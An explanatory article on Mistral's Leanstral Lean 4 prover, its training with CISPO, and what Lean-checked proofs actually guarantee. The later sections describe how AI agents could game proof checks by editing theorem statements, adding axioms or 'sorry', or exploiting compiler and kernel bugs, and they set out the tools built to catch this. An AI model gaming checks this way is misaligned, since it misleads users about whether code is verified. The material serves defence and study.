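# Leanstral among AI theorem provers and verified-code systems in early 2026

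## Lean, specifications and AI provers: the basics

Leanstral is a language model that writes and repairs proofs in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The French company Mistral AI released the model on 16 March 2026, with its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, and called it "the first open-source code agent designed for Lean 4".

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every step of each proof. Such systems are decades older than language models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, traces their common architecture to two programs called LCF, at Stanford and Edinburgh. Mathematicians later formalized the four-colour theorem in Coq (recently renamed Rocq), and engineers used Isabelle to verify seL4, the core of an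 operating system. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Its older rivals can also check the logic of a proof, but according to *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026), none matches Lean in number of users or in scale. Lean 4, which dates from 2021, uses one language for programs and proofs. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean*, a talk from March, that this removes the need to translate a program before proving something about it.

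### One function, one statement, one proof

The function in this Lean file comes from *Functional Programming in Lean*, the official introduction to the language. The theorem below it states and proves a claim about the function.

```lean
def maximum (n : Nat) (k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < k then k else n

theorem maximum_ge (n k : Nat) :
    n ≤ maximum n k ∧ k ≤ maximum n k := by
  unfold maximum
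  split
  · omega
  · omega
```

The `def` is the program. It takes two natural numbers (type `Nat`, whole numbers from 0 up) and returns a natural number. Given 5 + 8 and 2 × 7, Lean works out 13 and 14, checks whether 13 < 14, and returns 14.

The specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, stands between the theorem's name and `:=`. In words, for any natural numbers n and k, both n and k are at most `maximum n k`. This condition doesn't include a way to compute the maximum, so a person could have settled on it before deciding how the function should work.

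Everything after `by` is the proof. The command `unfold maximum` replaces the function's name with its body, so the goal now contains the `if`. Then `split` makes one case for each branch. If n < k, the function returns k, and the proof must show that n ≤ k and k ≤ k. Otherwise, the function returns n, and the proof must show that n ≤ n and k ≤ n. `omega`, a built-in procedure for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, proves both cases. The proof adds nothing to the running program because the compiler generates no code for proofs, as Lean's *Axioms* explains.

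Running the function on 13 and 14 tests one pair of inputs, while the theorem covers all of the infinitely many pairs. Suppose a programmer had swapped the branches and written `if n < k then n else k`. The program and the theorem's statement would still compile, but both calls to `omega` would fail, so the programmer would not have to think of a test that exposes the mistake. One such test is 3 and 5, for which the faulty function returns 3, and 5 is not at most 3.

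A function that returned n + k would pass, however, since this specification never requires the result to be one of the inputs. *P$^{3}$* (2026), a paper on planning a program together with its proof, uses a stricter specification for the similar task of finding the maximum of a list. The result must be in the list and at least as large as every element. The paper then gives two programs that meet this specification. One is recursive, and its proof follows the program's structure case by case. The other keeps a running maximum as it goes through the list, and its proof first needs a separate lemma about arbitrary starting values, which has little to do with maxima. Both programs return the same answers, so the choice between them mainly affects how hard the proof is to write.

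Lean separates statement from proof in pure mathematics as well. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a line of code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The false statement still compiles, although a proof of it would not.

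### Tactics, the kernel and the things a proof rests on

Commands such as `unfold`, `split` and `omega` are tactics, which turn the current goal into simpler goals or close it. Together they build a proof term, a formal expression that records the whole argument. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, only checks this term and accepts or rejects it. According to Lean's *Language Reference*, a bug in a tactic does not threaten soundness, because the kernel still checks any term the tactic builds. The kernel checks a proof from an AI model the same way, so nobody needs to trust or even read the model's reasoning.

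AI models had become good at finding bugs, and in 2026 they found some in the Lean kernel itself. In response, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since version 4.35.0. A single command rechecks a whole development with all of them, so a false proof would have to get past every one. One of the four, con-leche, has been proved consistent on the assumption that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel has checked that proof. In *Riemann con leche*, con-leche's creator, Breitner (2026), calls the worry about AI agents sneaking false proofs past the kernel theoretical so far, having seen no agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the community used con-leche to check it.

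Most proofs build on earlier results. Mathlib, the community's library of formalized mathematics, has over two million lines of code. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as covering most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics. To use a lemma from Mathlib, a prover (an AI system that writes formal proofs) needs the lemma's exact name, so many provers come with a search tool.

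`sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, so an author can state a lemma now and prove it later, but any theorem that relies on a `sorry` remains unproved.

An axiom is a statement that Lean takes as true without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. Users can declare more, but a single false axiom lets Lean prove false statements such as 2 = 5. Internally, `sorry` is also an axiom, and it can prove anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. It therefore reveals a `sorry` in an earlier lemma, which the editor's check marks do not, according to Lean's reference manual.

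### Why a language model suits this work

A language model produces likely text, which is often wrong. Someone has to check an essay or an ordinary program for errors, but Lean checks proofs automatically, and when it rejects one, it gives an error message and the error's location. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, presents this as an advantage over verification languages such as Dafny, which pass the proof to an automatic solver. The solver works as a black box, and its failures are hard to debug. A Lean proof has explicit intermediate steps, so a model can find the one that failed and repair it.

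The simplest way to use the result of Lean's check is to have the model try again when a proof fails. This requires a harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs it in a loop and checks its results. Yao built one with two tools, one that searches Mathlib and one that submits code and proof to the Lean compiler and returns any errors. A code agent is a model that works this way over many steps, editing files, running commands and reacting to the results.

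Yao's measurements show how much the loop can matter. Each of the 423 test tasks gave the model a formal specification and required a program and a proof. In a simpler harness, with five attempts, no search tool and no reasoning before the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks. In the new harness it solved 60.3% within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within fifty. The rise from 24.6% to 60.3% has several causes, since Yao added reasoning, search and a continuous conversation at once. The further rise to 95.0% came only from more calls. On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, GPT-5.4 had solved 12 after ten calls, 20 after twenty and 42 after thirty.

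Extra turns helped weaker models less. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 14.2% to 24.6% over the same range, so extra turns don't make up for a weak model. But scores have risen quickly. In 2025 the best general-purpose model that Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, completed 4.9% of VERINA's proofs in a single try. A year later GPT-5.4, with fifty calls, solved 96.3% of the tasks that Yao took from that benchmark.

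A harness also has to guard against cheating, because a model can make an error message disappear without proving anything. Yao's simpler harness rejected any answer that contained `sorry`, declared a new axiom or used one of several other known ways around the check.

The verdict can train a model as well. In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give a proof Y the score g(Y) = 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. The model writes a group of proofs of the same theorem, and each proof's advantage measures how far it did better or worse than the group:

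$$A_i = \frac{g(Y_i) - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

If Lean accepts two out of eight proofs, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted proof gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. Training then makes the accepted proofs more likely and the rejected ones less likely, without human grading.

If Lean rejects all eight, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, which is a real problem with hard theorems. Kim and Yun add a finer signal that is still available in this case. In a failed proof, they score the tactics before the first error differently from those at or after it. The benefit was modest. With 64 attempts per problem, the prover STP-Lean went from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F, a set of competition problems, and stayed at about 19% on another benchmark, ProofNet.

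AI provers have been trained on verified proofs for some years. GPT-f, an early prover from OpenAI, was repeatedly retrained on its own verified proofs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), it proved roughly 57% of a library in the proof language Metamath, compared with 21% for the previous best system. The DeepSeek-Prover models later applied reinforcement learning to Lean.

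### Attempts and their cost

A prover's score means little without the number of attempts it was allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts solves it. This suits Lean because one correct proof is enough, and the kernel can identify it by checking each attempt. The same measure would overstate performance at writing essays, since someone would still have to read through 64 attempts to find the good one.

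If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, pass@k would equal 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A prover that succeeds one time in ten would reach about 97% with 32 attempts. Real scores rise much more slowly. STP-Lean, before Kim and Yun's extra training, solved 55.9% of miniF2F with 32 attempts and 56.7% with 64. A prover solves some problems almost every time and others almost never, so doubling the attempts helps only with those in between. In Yao's harness, each call can build on earlier errors and some calls only search the library, so fifty calls are not equivalent to pass@50.

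The computation needed for a proof attempt depends largely on the model's active parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a sparse model uses only some of them, the active parameters, to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Mistral's model card, *Leanstral* (2026), lists 119 billion parameters, of which 6.5 billion are active. The model therefore uses about one parameter in eighteen for each token, although the machine running it still has to store all of them.

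Leanstral is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public. People with suitable hardware can run it themselves as many times per theorem as they like, without paying per call.

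## What Mistral released and how Leanstral works

Mistral AI announced Leanstral as an "Open-Source foundation for trustworthy vibe-coding". Vibe-coding means asking an AI for software in plain language and accepting the code without reading much of it. Mistral hopes that people will specify what a program must do, and a model will then write the program and prove that it meets the specification.

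Besides the downloadable weights, the 16 March release included a Lean mode in Mistral Vibe, the company's open-source command-line coding assistant, and a free test endpoint that let other programs query the model on Mistral's servers. Mistral planned to keep the endpoint free or nearly free for a limited period to collect feedback and usage data for later models. The company also promised a technical report on the training and a new benchmark, FLTEval, which tests models on real changes to the Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

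Mistral AI's *Changelog* dates the release of Leanstral's successor, Leanstral 1.5, to 30 June 2026. The announcement, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), followed on 2 July. Mistral retired the March endpoint on 30 June and referred its users to the new version. The endpoint for 1.5 closed on 30 September, as Mistral had said it would from the start, and the changelog shows no further Leanstral up to 22 October. Closing an endpoint doesn't affect downloaded weights, and Mistral continued to list the March model as active after its endpoint had closed.

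| | Leanstral | Leanstral 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 16 March 2026 | 30 June 2026, announced 2 July |
| End of free endpoint | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Parameters (total / active) | 119 billion / 6.5 billion | the same |
| Context window | 256k tokens | the same |
| Training, as announced | aimed at work in real Lean repositories and at one set of Lean tools | three stages, ending in reinforcement learning with CISPO in two environments |
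| Demonstrations | repair of a broken rewrite, translation from Rocq | running-time proof for AVL trees, search for bugs in Rust code |

### What the sparse architecture saves

Both versions belong to the family of Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model that Mistral released on the same day as the first Leanstral. They use a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary language model, each layer has one large block of parameters that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a routing component that picks a few of them for each token. Leanstral has 128 experts and uses four per token.

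Four out of 128 is one in 32, yet the active parameters are about one in eighteen of the total. The difference comes from the parts outside the experts, such as the attention mechanism, which every token passes through. If E is the number of parameters in the experts, S the number elsewhere (both in billions), and all experts are the same size, then

$$S + E = 119, \qquad S + \frac{E}{32} = 6.5,$$

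which gives E ≈ 116 and S ≈ 3. Nearly all of the model therefore consists of experts, and most of them are idle for any given token.

Sparsity reduces the computation needed for each token. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Leanstral needs about 13 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 238 billion. The open models that Mistral chose for comparison in March are also sparse, but they have more active parameters: 17 billion in Qwen3.5, 32 billion in Kimi-K2.5 and 40 billion in GLM-5. When each token costs less, a prover can make more attempts, or longer ones, for the same money.

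Sparsity does not save storage, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. The software developer Simon Willison noted that Mistral Small 4 takes up 242 GB, which is consistent with two bytes for each of 119 billion parameters. Mistral's sample command for running Leanstral splits it across four graphics processors. A user called mvid published *Leanstral-2603 MLX 3-bit*, a version with about three bits per parameter, which reduces the minimum storage to roughly 45 GB but loses some precision.

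The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 256k tokens. Files the model has read, errors Lean has returned and the model's own reasoning all count towards this limit. Mistral recommends staying at or below 200k tokens. Users can turn reasoning off for quick answers or set it to high for complex tasks. The model also accepts images.

### One working session

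According to Mistral AI's *Agents*, part of Vibe's documentation, a Vibe agent is a group of settings: a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a choice of model, a set of tools, rules for when to ask the user's permission, and a prompt for condensing long conversations. A user installs the Lean agent with the command `/leanstall` and starts it from the project's directory.

The model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes the tool's name and inputs, Vibe runs the tool, and the result goes into the conversation for the model's next step. In an example from the March model card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 119B A6B*, a user asks whether a short Lean program about a machine with three states compiles, and the model replies by calling a tool named `lean_run_code` with the program as input.

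Many of the tools for Lean come from *lean-lsp-mcp* (Dressler, 2025), a free add-on that also works with other coding assistants. It connects the model to Lean's language server, the background process that shows a human user the current goals and errors in an editor. It does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to language models. Mistral trained the March model specifically to work well with this add-on, but Vibe users have to install it separately.

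The sample outputs in Dressler's documentation show what the model receives. They concern a finite, nonempty set S and a family P of its subsets. Any two members of P overlap, and no other subset can be added because each one fails to overlap with some member. The theorem is that P contains exactly half of the subsets of S, or 2^(|S|−1). The idea of the proof is to pair each subset with its complement. The two never overlap, so P can't contain both, but it must contain one of them because no more subsets can be added.

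Suppose a user has written part of this proof in Lean and asks Leanstral to finish it. Vibe first gives the model an overview of the project's files and recent changes. The model can find the gaps by searching for `sorry` with `grep`, open the file with `read`, and request an outline that lists each definition and theorem with its type. It then uses `edit` to replace part of the proof.

To see the effect, the model calls `lean_goal` for a particular line, which returns every fact available at that point and the statement still to be proved. In Dressler's sample, the facts already include both halves of the pairing argument, and the remaining goal is the count, `P.card = 2 ^ (Fintype.card S - 1)`. Another tool, `lean_diagnostic_messages`, returns errors with their positions. One sample error is that the simplification tactic `simp` made no progress on line 20. Another is that line 21 used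 `h_empty` as a function, when it is only the fact that a set and its complement have nothing in common.

Before its next revision, the model can use `lean_multi_attempt` to test several tactics at the same position. The documentation shows two attempts at the count. The first tries to rewrite the goal with a lemma called `Nat.pow_sub`, and Lean returns an unknown-name error. The second, `by_contra`, assumes that the count is wrong, which leaves a contradiction to derive. It runs without an error but may not lead to a proof.

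Language models often invent lemma names, and several of the tools address this. One searches the project and the standard library for a name, while others search Mathlib by description, such as "Cauchy Schwarz", or by the shape of a formula. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on using Lean to check reformulated optimization problems, states that a model hallucinates less when it can look up the underlying definitions. Once no goals or errors remain, `lean_verify` lists the theorem's axioms, as `#print axioms` does.

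Such a session can run for hours, and some individual steps are slow. Mistral's sample settings allow a shell command twenty minutes to finish and raise the limit for the Lean tools from Vibe's usual one minute to ten. Depending on the permission rules, Vibe may pause for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. *Mistral Vibe*, Mistral AI's guide to the harness, also describes subagents, which work on part of a task in a separate conversation to save space in the main one.

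When the conversation gets too long, Vibe compacts it by having the model summarize the work so far, and the session continues from the summary instead of the full record. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* sets this to happen at 168,000 tokens in its example for running the model locally. The server in that example accepts 200,000 tokens, which leaves 32,000, the maximum length of one reply in Mistral's sample code.

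The Lean files are on disk, so compaction doesn't change them, and the model can reopen the proof and retrieve the current goal afterward. Failed ideas are easier to lose. If the summary omits why an approach didn't work, the model may well try it again.

### How Mistral trained it

Mistral disclosed little about training in March. It had optimized the model for proof engineering, meaning work on proofs inside a larger Lean project, and not only for single competition problems. The July announcement is more specific, but it describes version 1.5, which may have been trained differently from the March model. The download page for 1.5 lists the March model as its base, which suggests that Mistral continued training from the earlier weights.

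Version 1.5 was trained in three stages. In mid-training, the model continues learning to predict text, as in its original training, but usually from material closer to its intended use. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate examples of good work. According to Mistral's changelog, version 1.5 has a better mixture of these examples and reasons over longer contexts. The last stage is reinforcement learning.

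For this last stage, the model was trained in two environments. In the multi-turn environment, it gets a statement to prove or disprove. It submits a proof and revises it using the compiler's errors until a proof compiles or the budget runs out. The option to disprove matters because formal statements are often wrong by accident, like the earlier version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allowed zeros. A model that could only prove statements would fail every attempt at such a statement and learn nothing from it, whereas a model that can also disprove them can succeed by proving the negation.

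In the code-agent environment, much as in the session above, the model works in an ordinary file system, where it edits files, runs shell commands and queries the language server. The tasks include filling gaps in the proofs of an existing repository and adding the lemmas this requires, and they can continue through several compactions. Because the model can edit any file, it could also make a theorem easier by changing its statement. To catch this, a list of target theorems is checked at the end with Mistral's version of *SafeVerify*, a program that compares the finished work with the original statements.

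### The CISPO update rule

The Chinese company MiniMax introduced CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization) in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). It starts from the same group-based advantage that Kim and Yun used, but applies it differently from older methods when updating the model.

Generating long attempts is expensive, so training usually takes several update steps from each batch. After the first step, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. To correct for this, the trainer compares the probability of each token under the current model with its probability under the old one:

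$$r_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here q is the problem, o with index i,t is token t of attempt i, and π is the probability a model assigns to that token given the tokens before it. A ratio of 3 means the token has become three times as likely.

Large ratios can destabilize training. Two widely used older methods, PPO and GRPO, deal with them by ignoring some tokens, such as those in a good attempt whose ratios have risen past a limit. MiniMax found that this removed the wrong tokens. Words like "Wait" and "Recheck", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning, were rare in its base model, so their ratios rose quickly. They dropped out after the first of the sixteen steps MiniMax took on each batch.

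CISPO limits the ratio and keeps the token. It maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|} \sum_i \sum_t \text{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\, A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

where the ratio with the hat is r cut off at a chosen maximum (and, optionally, a minimum), A is the advantage of the attempt, and |o| is its length in tokens. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the cut-off ratio as a fixed number.

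In the earlier example with two successes in eight, an accepted proof has an advantage of +1.73. Suppose it contains the word "Wait", which had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote it and has 0.03 after one step, a ratio of 3. If the limit is 1.2, PPO and GRPO give this token no weight in the next step. CISPO replaces 3 with 1.2, so the token still pushes the model towards "Wait" in that position, with a weight of 1.2 × 1.73, or about 2.08. Without any limit, the weight would be 5.19.

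The cut-off makes updates more stable but the correction slightly inaccurate. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes unstable updates as a particular problem in large mixture-of-experts models, so the method is a natural choice for Leanstral. Dividing by the total number of tokens in the group also gives each token the same weight, however long the attempt it comes from.

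MiniMax compared the methods by training the same 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On questions from the American competition AIME, CISPO matched DAPO, an improved version of GRPO, after half as many training steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO reached the highest eventual performance among the past year's methods.

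### The March demonstrations

Mistral's first example was a question from the Proof Assistants Stack Exchange about a script that had stopped compiling in a test release of Lean 4.29.0. That release was too recent to be in Leanstral's training data, so the model couldn't have memorized the answer. The script failed because `rw`, a tactic that replaces an expression in the goal with an equal one, no longer matched an expression whose type involved `T2`, another name for lists of true-or-false values.

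Leanstral wrote test code that reproduced the failure, traced it to the definition of `T2` and proposed changing one word:

```lean
def T2 := List Bool       -- before
abbrev T2 := List Bool    -- after
```

`T2` and `List Bool` are equal by definition with either keyword, but the keyword affects how readily Lean expands the name. When `rw` searches for a match, it generally doesn't expand an ordinary `def`, so `T2` fails to match `List Bool` in the pattern. Lean expands an `abbrev` freely, so the match succeeds. The fix is small, but the fault was in the definition rather than the proof step that failed, and a model that kept rewriting that step could have missed it.

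For the second example, Mistral copied definitions in Rocq from a Princeton course page and asked for a Lean version. They describe Imp, a toy programming language with assignments, conditions and `while` loops. The central definition is a relation, written c / st ⇒ st′, which means that the command c, started in state st, can finish in state st′. It has seven rules. The one for running two commands in sequence is

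$$\frac{c_1 / st \Rightarrow st' \qquad c_2 / st' \Rightarrow st''}{(c_1; c_2) / st \Rightarrow st''}$$

so if the first command leads from st to st′, and the second from there to st″, the sequence leads from st to st″. A relation suits a language with loops, because a program that runs forever just has no final state. An ordinary Lean function would have to terminate on every input.

Leanstral translated the rules and recreated the arrow notation. Mistral then gave it statements about Imp programs in Rocq without their proofs, and the model translated and proved some of them. One concerns a command `plus2`, which adds 2 to the variable X. If X has the value n before the command runs, it has the value n + 2 afterwards. The proof works by finding which of the seven rules could have produced the final state. Only the assignment rule fits, and it sets X to its old value plus 2, which is n +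 2.

This is a textbook exercise, and Mistral chose both examples itself, so they are weak evidence of how often such requests succeed. AI agents have since translated Rocq to Lean on a much larger scale. In *CompCert4Lean*, a paper from November 2026, one expert directed parallel agents that translated a whole verified C compiler in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction.

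### The AVL-tree proof

The July demonstration was much longer. Leanstral 1.5 had to prove that insertion and deletion in an existing AVL tree implementation take O(log n) time, meaning that the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items n. An AVL tree stores items in sorted order in a branching structure where each node has up to two subtrees, whose heights may differ by at most one. When an insertion or deletion breaks this rule, the program restores it by rearranging nodes along the path between the root and the change.

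Lean doesn't normally track how long a program takes, so the implementation used `TimeM`, a wrapper that carries a step count along with each result. This makes it possible to prove theorems about running time, but it mixes the counting with the program's own logic. Leanstral had to unfold the wrapper layer by layer to expose the count. It used induction on the structure of the tree, which proves a claim for a tree from the same claim for its subtrees, and handled each rebalancing case separately.

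For insertion, the result was a bound of the form

$$T_{\text{insert}} \le 48h + c$$

where h is the height of the tree and c is a constant. Mistral calls this almost tight. The number 48 depends on what `TimeM` counts as a step, so it doesn't translate directly into seconds on a processor.

The proof also had to relate height to the number of items. The standard argument considers N(h), the smallest number of items that an AVL tree of height h can hold. Such a tree has a root, one subtree of height h − 1 and one of height h − 2, so

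$$N(h) = 1 + N(h-1) + N(h-2) > 2N(h-2).$$

Two extra levels require more than twice as many items, so the height is at most about 2 log₂ n. For a million items, that is at most about 40 levels, and an insertion takes at most about 1,900 counted steps plus the constant.

The proof took more than 2.7 million tokens, over ten times the context window, and 22 compactions, with about 120,000 tokens between compactions on average. Mistral trained version 1.5 mainly for mathematics, but the code-agent environment included tasks that continued through several compactions, and this proof depended on the ability to keep working across them.

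## What a proof checked by Lean guarantees about code

When Leanstral proves something about a program, the result has the form

$$A \vdash S(P)$$

which means that the program P has the property S, given the axioms A. A claim that a model "formally proves its output" can mean this and no more. P is the program as defined in Lean, S is the specification, and ⊢ stands for a derivation that the kernel has accepted.

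The result can therefore fall short of what a user needs in five ways. S may leave out something the user cares about, or the submitted file may prove a different statement. A may include a false axiom, the kernel may accept an invalid derivation, or the computer may run something other than P. Each of these happened in 2026, though often in demonstrations.

### The statement

The specification of `maximum`, that the result is at least as large as each input, also holds for addition. A second theorem about `maximum` closes the gap:

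```lean
theorem sum_ge (n k : Nat) :
    n ≤ n + k ∧ k ≤ n + k := by
  omega

theorem maximum_is_input (n k : Nat) :
    maximum n k = n ∨ maximum n k = k := by
  unfold maximum
  split <;> omega
```

The new condition is that the result equals one of the inputs. Addition fails it, since 13 + 14 is 27. Every function that meets both conditions returns the same answers as `maximum`. If the function returns n, the first condition gives k ≤ n, so n is the larger number, and the same argument works for k.

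Few real specifications are this complete, and even this one doesn't limit running time, so a function that counted up from zero until it reached the answer would also satisfy it.

A more realistic case is lean-zip, an implementation of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems, which *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reproduces, states that for any data d of less than one gigabyte and any compression level,

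$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \text{level})) = d$$

Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy this equation without compressing anything. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, but someone who read only this theorem could easily miss that it doesn't require compression.

A statement can also look right and mean something else. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated it by requiring the sum of the two primes minus the target to equal zero. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the faulty statement for every even number from 6 upwards.

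The statement as written is true, and all six kernel checks correctly accepted its proof. But 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 targets that Karazoupis checked with exact arithmetic.

### The submitted file

An agent that can edit files can also change the theorem it was supposed to prove. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. It describes a series of increasingly strict checks:

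| Check | What it additionally rules out |
|---|---|
| Compilation without errors or warnings | gaps in the theorem's own proof, honest bugs in tactics |
| `#print axioms` | gaps in earlier lemmas, unexpected axioms |
| `lean4checker` | stored theorems that never passed through the kernel |
| Comparator | a changed statement, code that attacks the check itself, a bug in only some of the kernels |

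SafeVerify, the program that Mistral adapted for training Leanstral 1.5, performs many of the same checks. It compares two compiled files. The target file contains the required definitions and theorems, with `sorry` in place of anything missing, and the submission should fill these gaps. SafeVerify replays the contents of both files in the kernel, then checks that everything in the target appears in the submission with the same name and type.

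SafeVerify also requires completed definitions to stay the same, so a submission can't redefine "sorted" to make a sorting program easier to verify. The submission may use only the three standard axioms. SafeVerify rejects functions marked `partial` or `unsafe`, since such a function could loop forever and still have the right type.

It doesn't replay imported files unless the user modifies it, and it doesn't look for annotations that make the compiler use different code from the definition. Its documentation recommends searching the source for these annotations separately. They matter more for software than for mathematics, because mathematicians rarely run the definitions in a theorem.

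The Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, built Comparator to judge AI proofs in mathematics competitions. It was still new when Leanstral came out. In late December, Rute (2025) had called it at best a beta version in *Does anyone use Comparator?* Comparator also checks a submission against a trusted file, but it is designed for submissions that may attack the computer doing the checking. Because Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile, Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as data, and checks that data outside the sandbox. It compares every definition the theorem's statement depends on, directly or indirectly, and it can use several kernels.

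Such tools work best when only the proof is missing. If an AI also has to write the program, the trusted file leaves a definition for it to fill in. Comparator can then check the definition's name and type and the proofs about it, but not whether the definition is what the user wanted. In one example from the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the task is to define a number greater than 37, and 38 is accepted. Similarly, if a task left `maximum` open and required only that the result be at least as large as each input, n + k would be accepted. The documentation therefore says that another reviewer, possibly a human, must check every solution of this kind.

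The axiom rule can change results. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench, a benchmark built from existing verification projects. Running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the model solved all 100 under the benchmark's rules but only 89 when Lwin allowed just the three standard axioms. Lemmas that were already in a project can bring in other axioms, so the other eleven results don't show that the model cheated.

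Some extra axioms are harmless, but others can make a proof worthless. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which showed a very short proof of the theorem with Lean's check marks beside it. The proof used native evaluation, which lets Lean run compiled code and take the result as an axiom. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the proof then also depends on the compiler.

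A function that cuts a piece out of a string should, by its definition, have returned the empty string for one extreme input, but its compiled version returned the whole string. These two results contradicted each other, which made it possible to prove any statement. The error was not in the kernel, and `#print axioms` listed the additional axiom, so SafeVerify's rule would have excluded the proof. Lean's developers corrected the function within five days.

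### The kernel

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false proof that passed Lean's standard checks in July 2026 without using a suspicious axiom. Ramana Kumar published the proof, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry`, on 25 July. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

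Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. The Lean team had a fix within an hour of the report.

The bug was in the code for nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel dropped some parameters from certain definitions of this kind before checking them, so it could accept a definition with an invalid parameter. Lean's front end, which processes a file before the kernel does, catches the error, so the bug could be reached only through metaprogramming, in which code sends a definition directly to the kernel.

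According to the Lean Language Reference's release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), Comparator did not provide protection. Kumar's file also passed nanoda, an independently written kernel, but only in a week-old version with an unrelated bug. The file exploited both that bug and the one in the official kernel. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types was ported from that kernel.

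In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, questioned whether independent checkers are worthwhile. They require the system to store complete proof objects, which take up a lot of memory, and Paulson knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in the Lean kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Because these mistakes came from a deliberate search, they don't show that independent checkers had been catching bad proofs in ordinary use, though such a search is the right test if the worry is an AI that looks for kernel bugs.

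The Collatz episode undermined the assumption that one kernel, or two when one is out of date, is enough to determine whether a hostile proof is valid. The mistake was in the implementation, not in Lean's logic. The episode gave little reason to doubt ordinary proofs, which people can recheck with the repaired kernels.

The verified kernels that Lean now includes are a more direct answer. Even con-leche, which has a consistency proof, could give wrong results if the compiler or runtime beneath it had a bug. De Moura reports that Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the result, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The proof used Aeneas, which translates safe Rust programs into Lean so that people can prove things about them. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so it makes sense to run both kernels.

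The last thing to trust is Lean's logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which showed that ordinary set theory can be translated into the kind of type theory behind Lean. A version of that type theory can also be translated into set theory with added axioms about certain very large infinite sets. Someone who accepts those axioms has little reason to worry about the logic, and a flaw in it is surely the smallest risk for a program that sorts a list or compresses a file.

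### From the Lean definition to the running program

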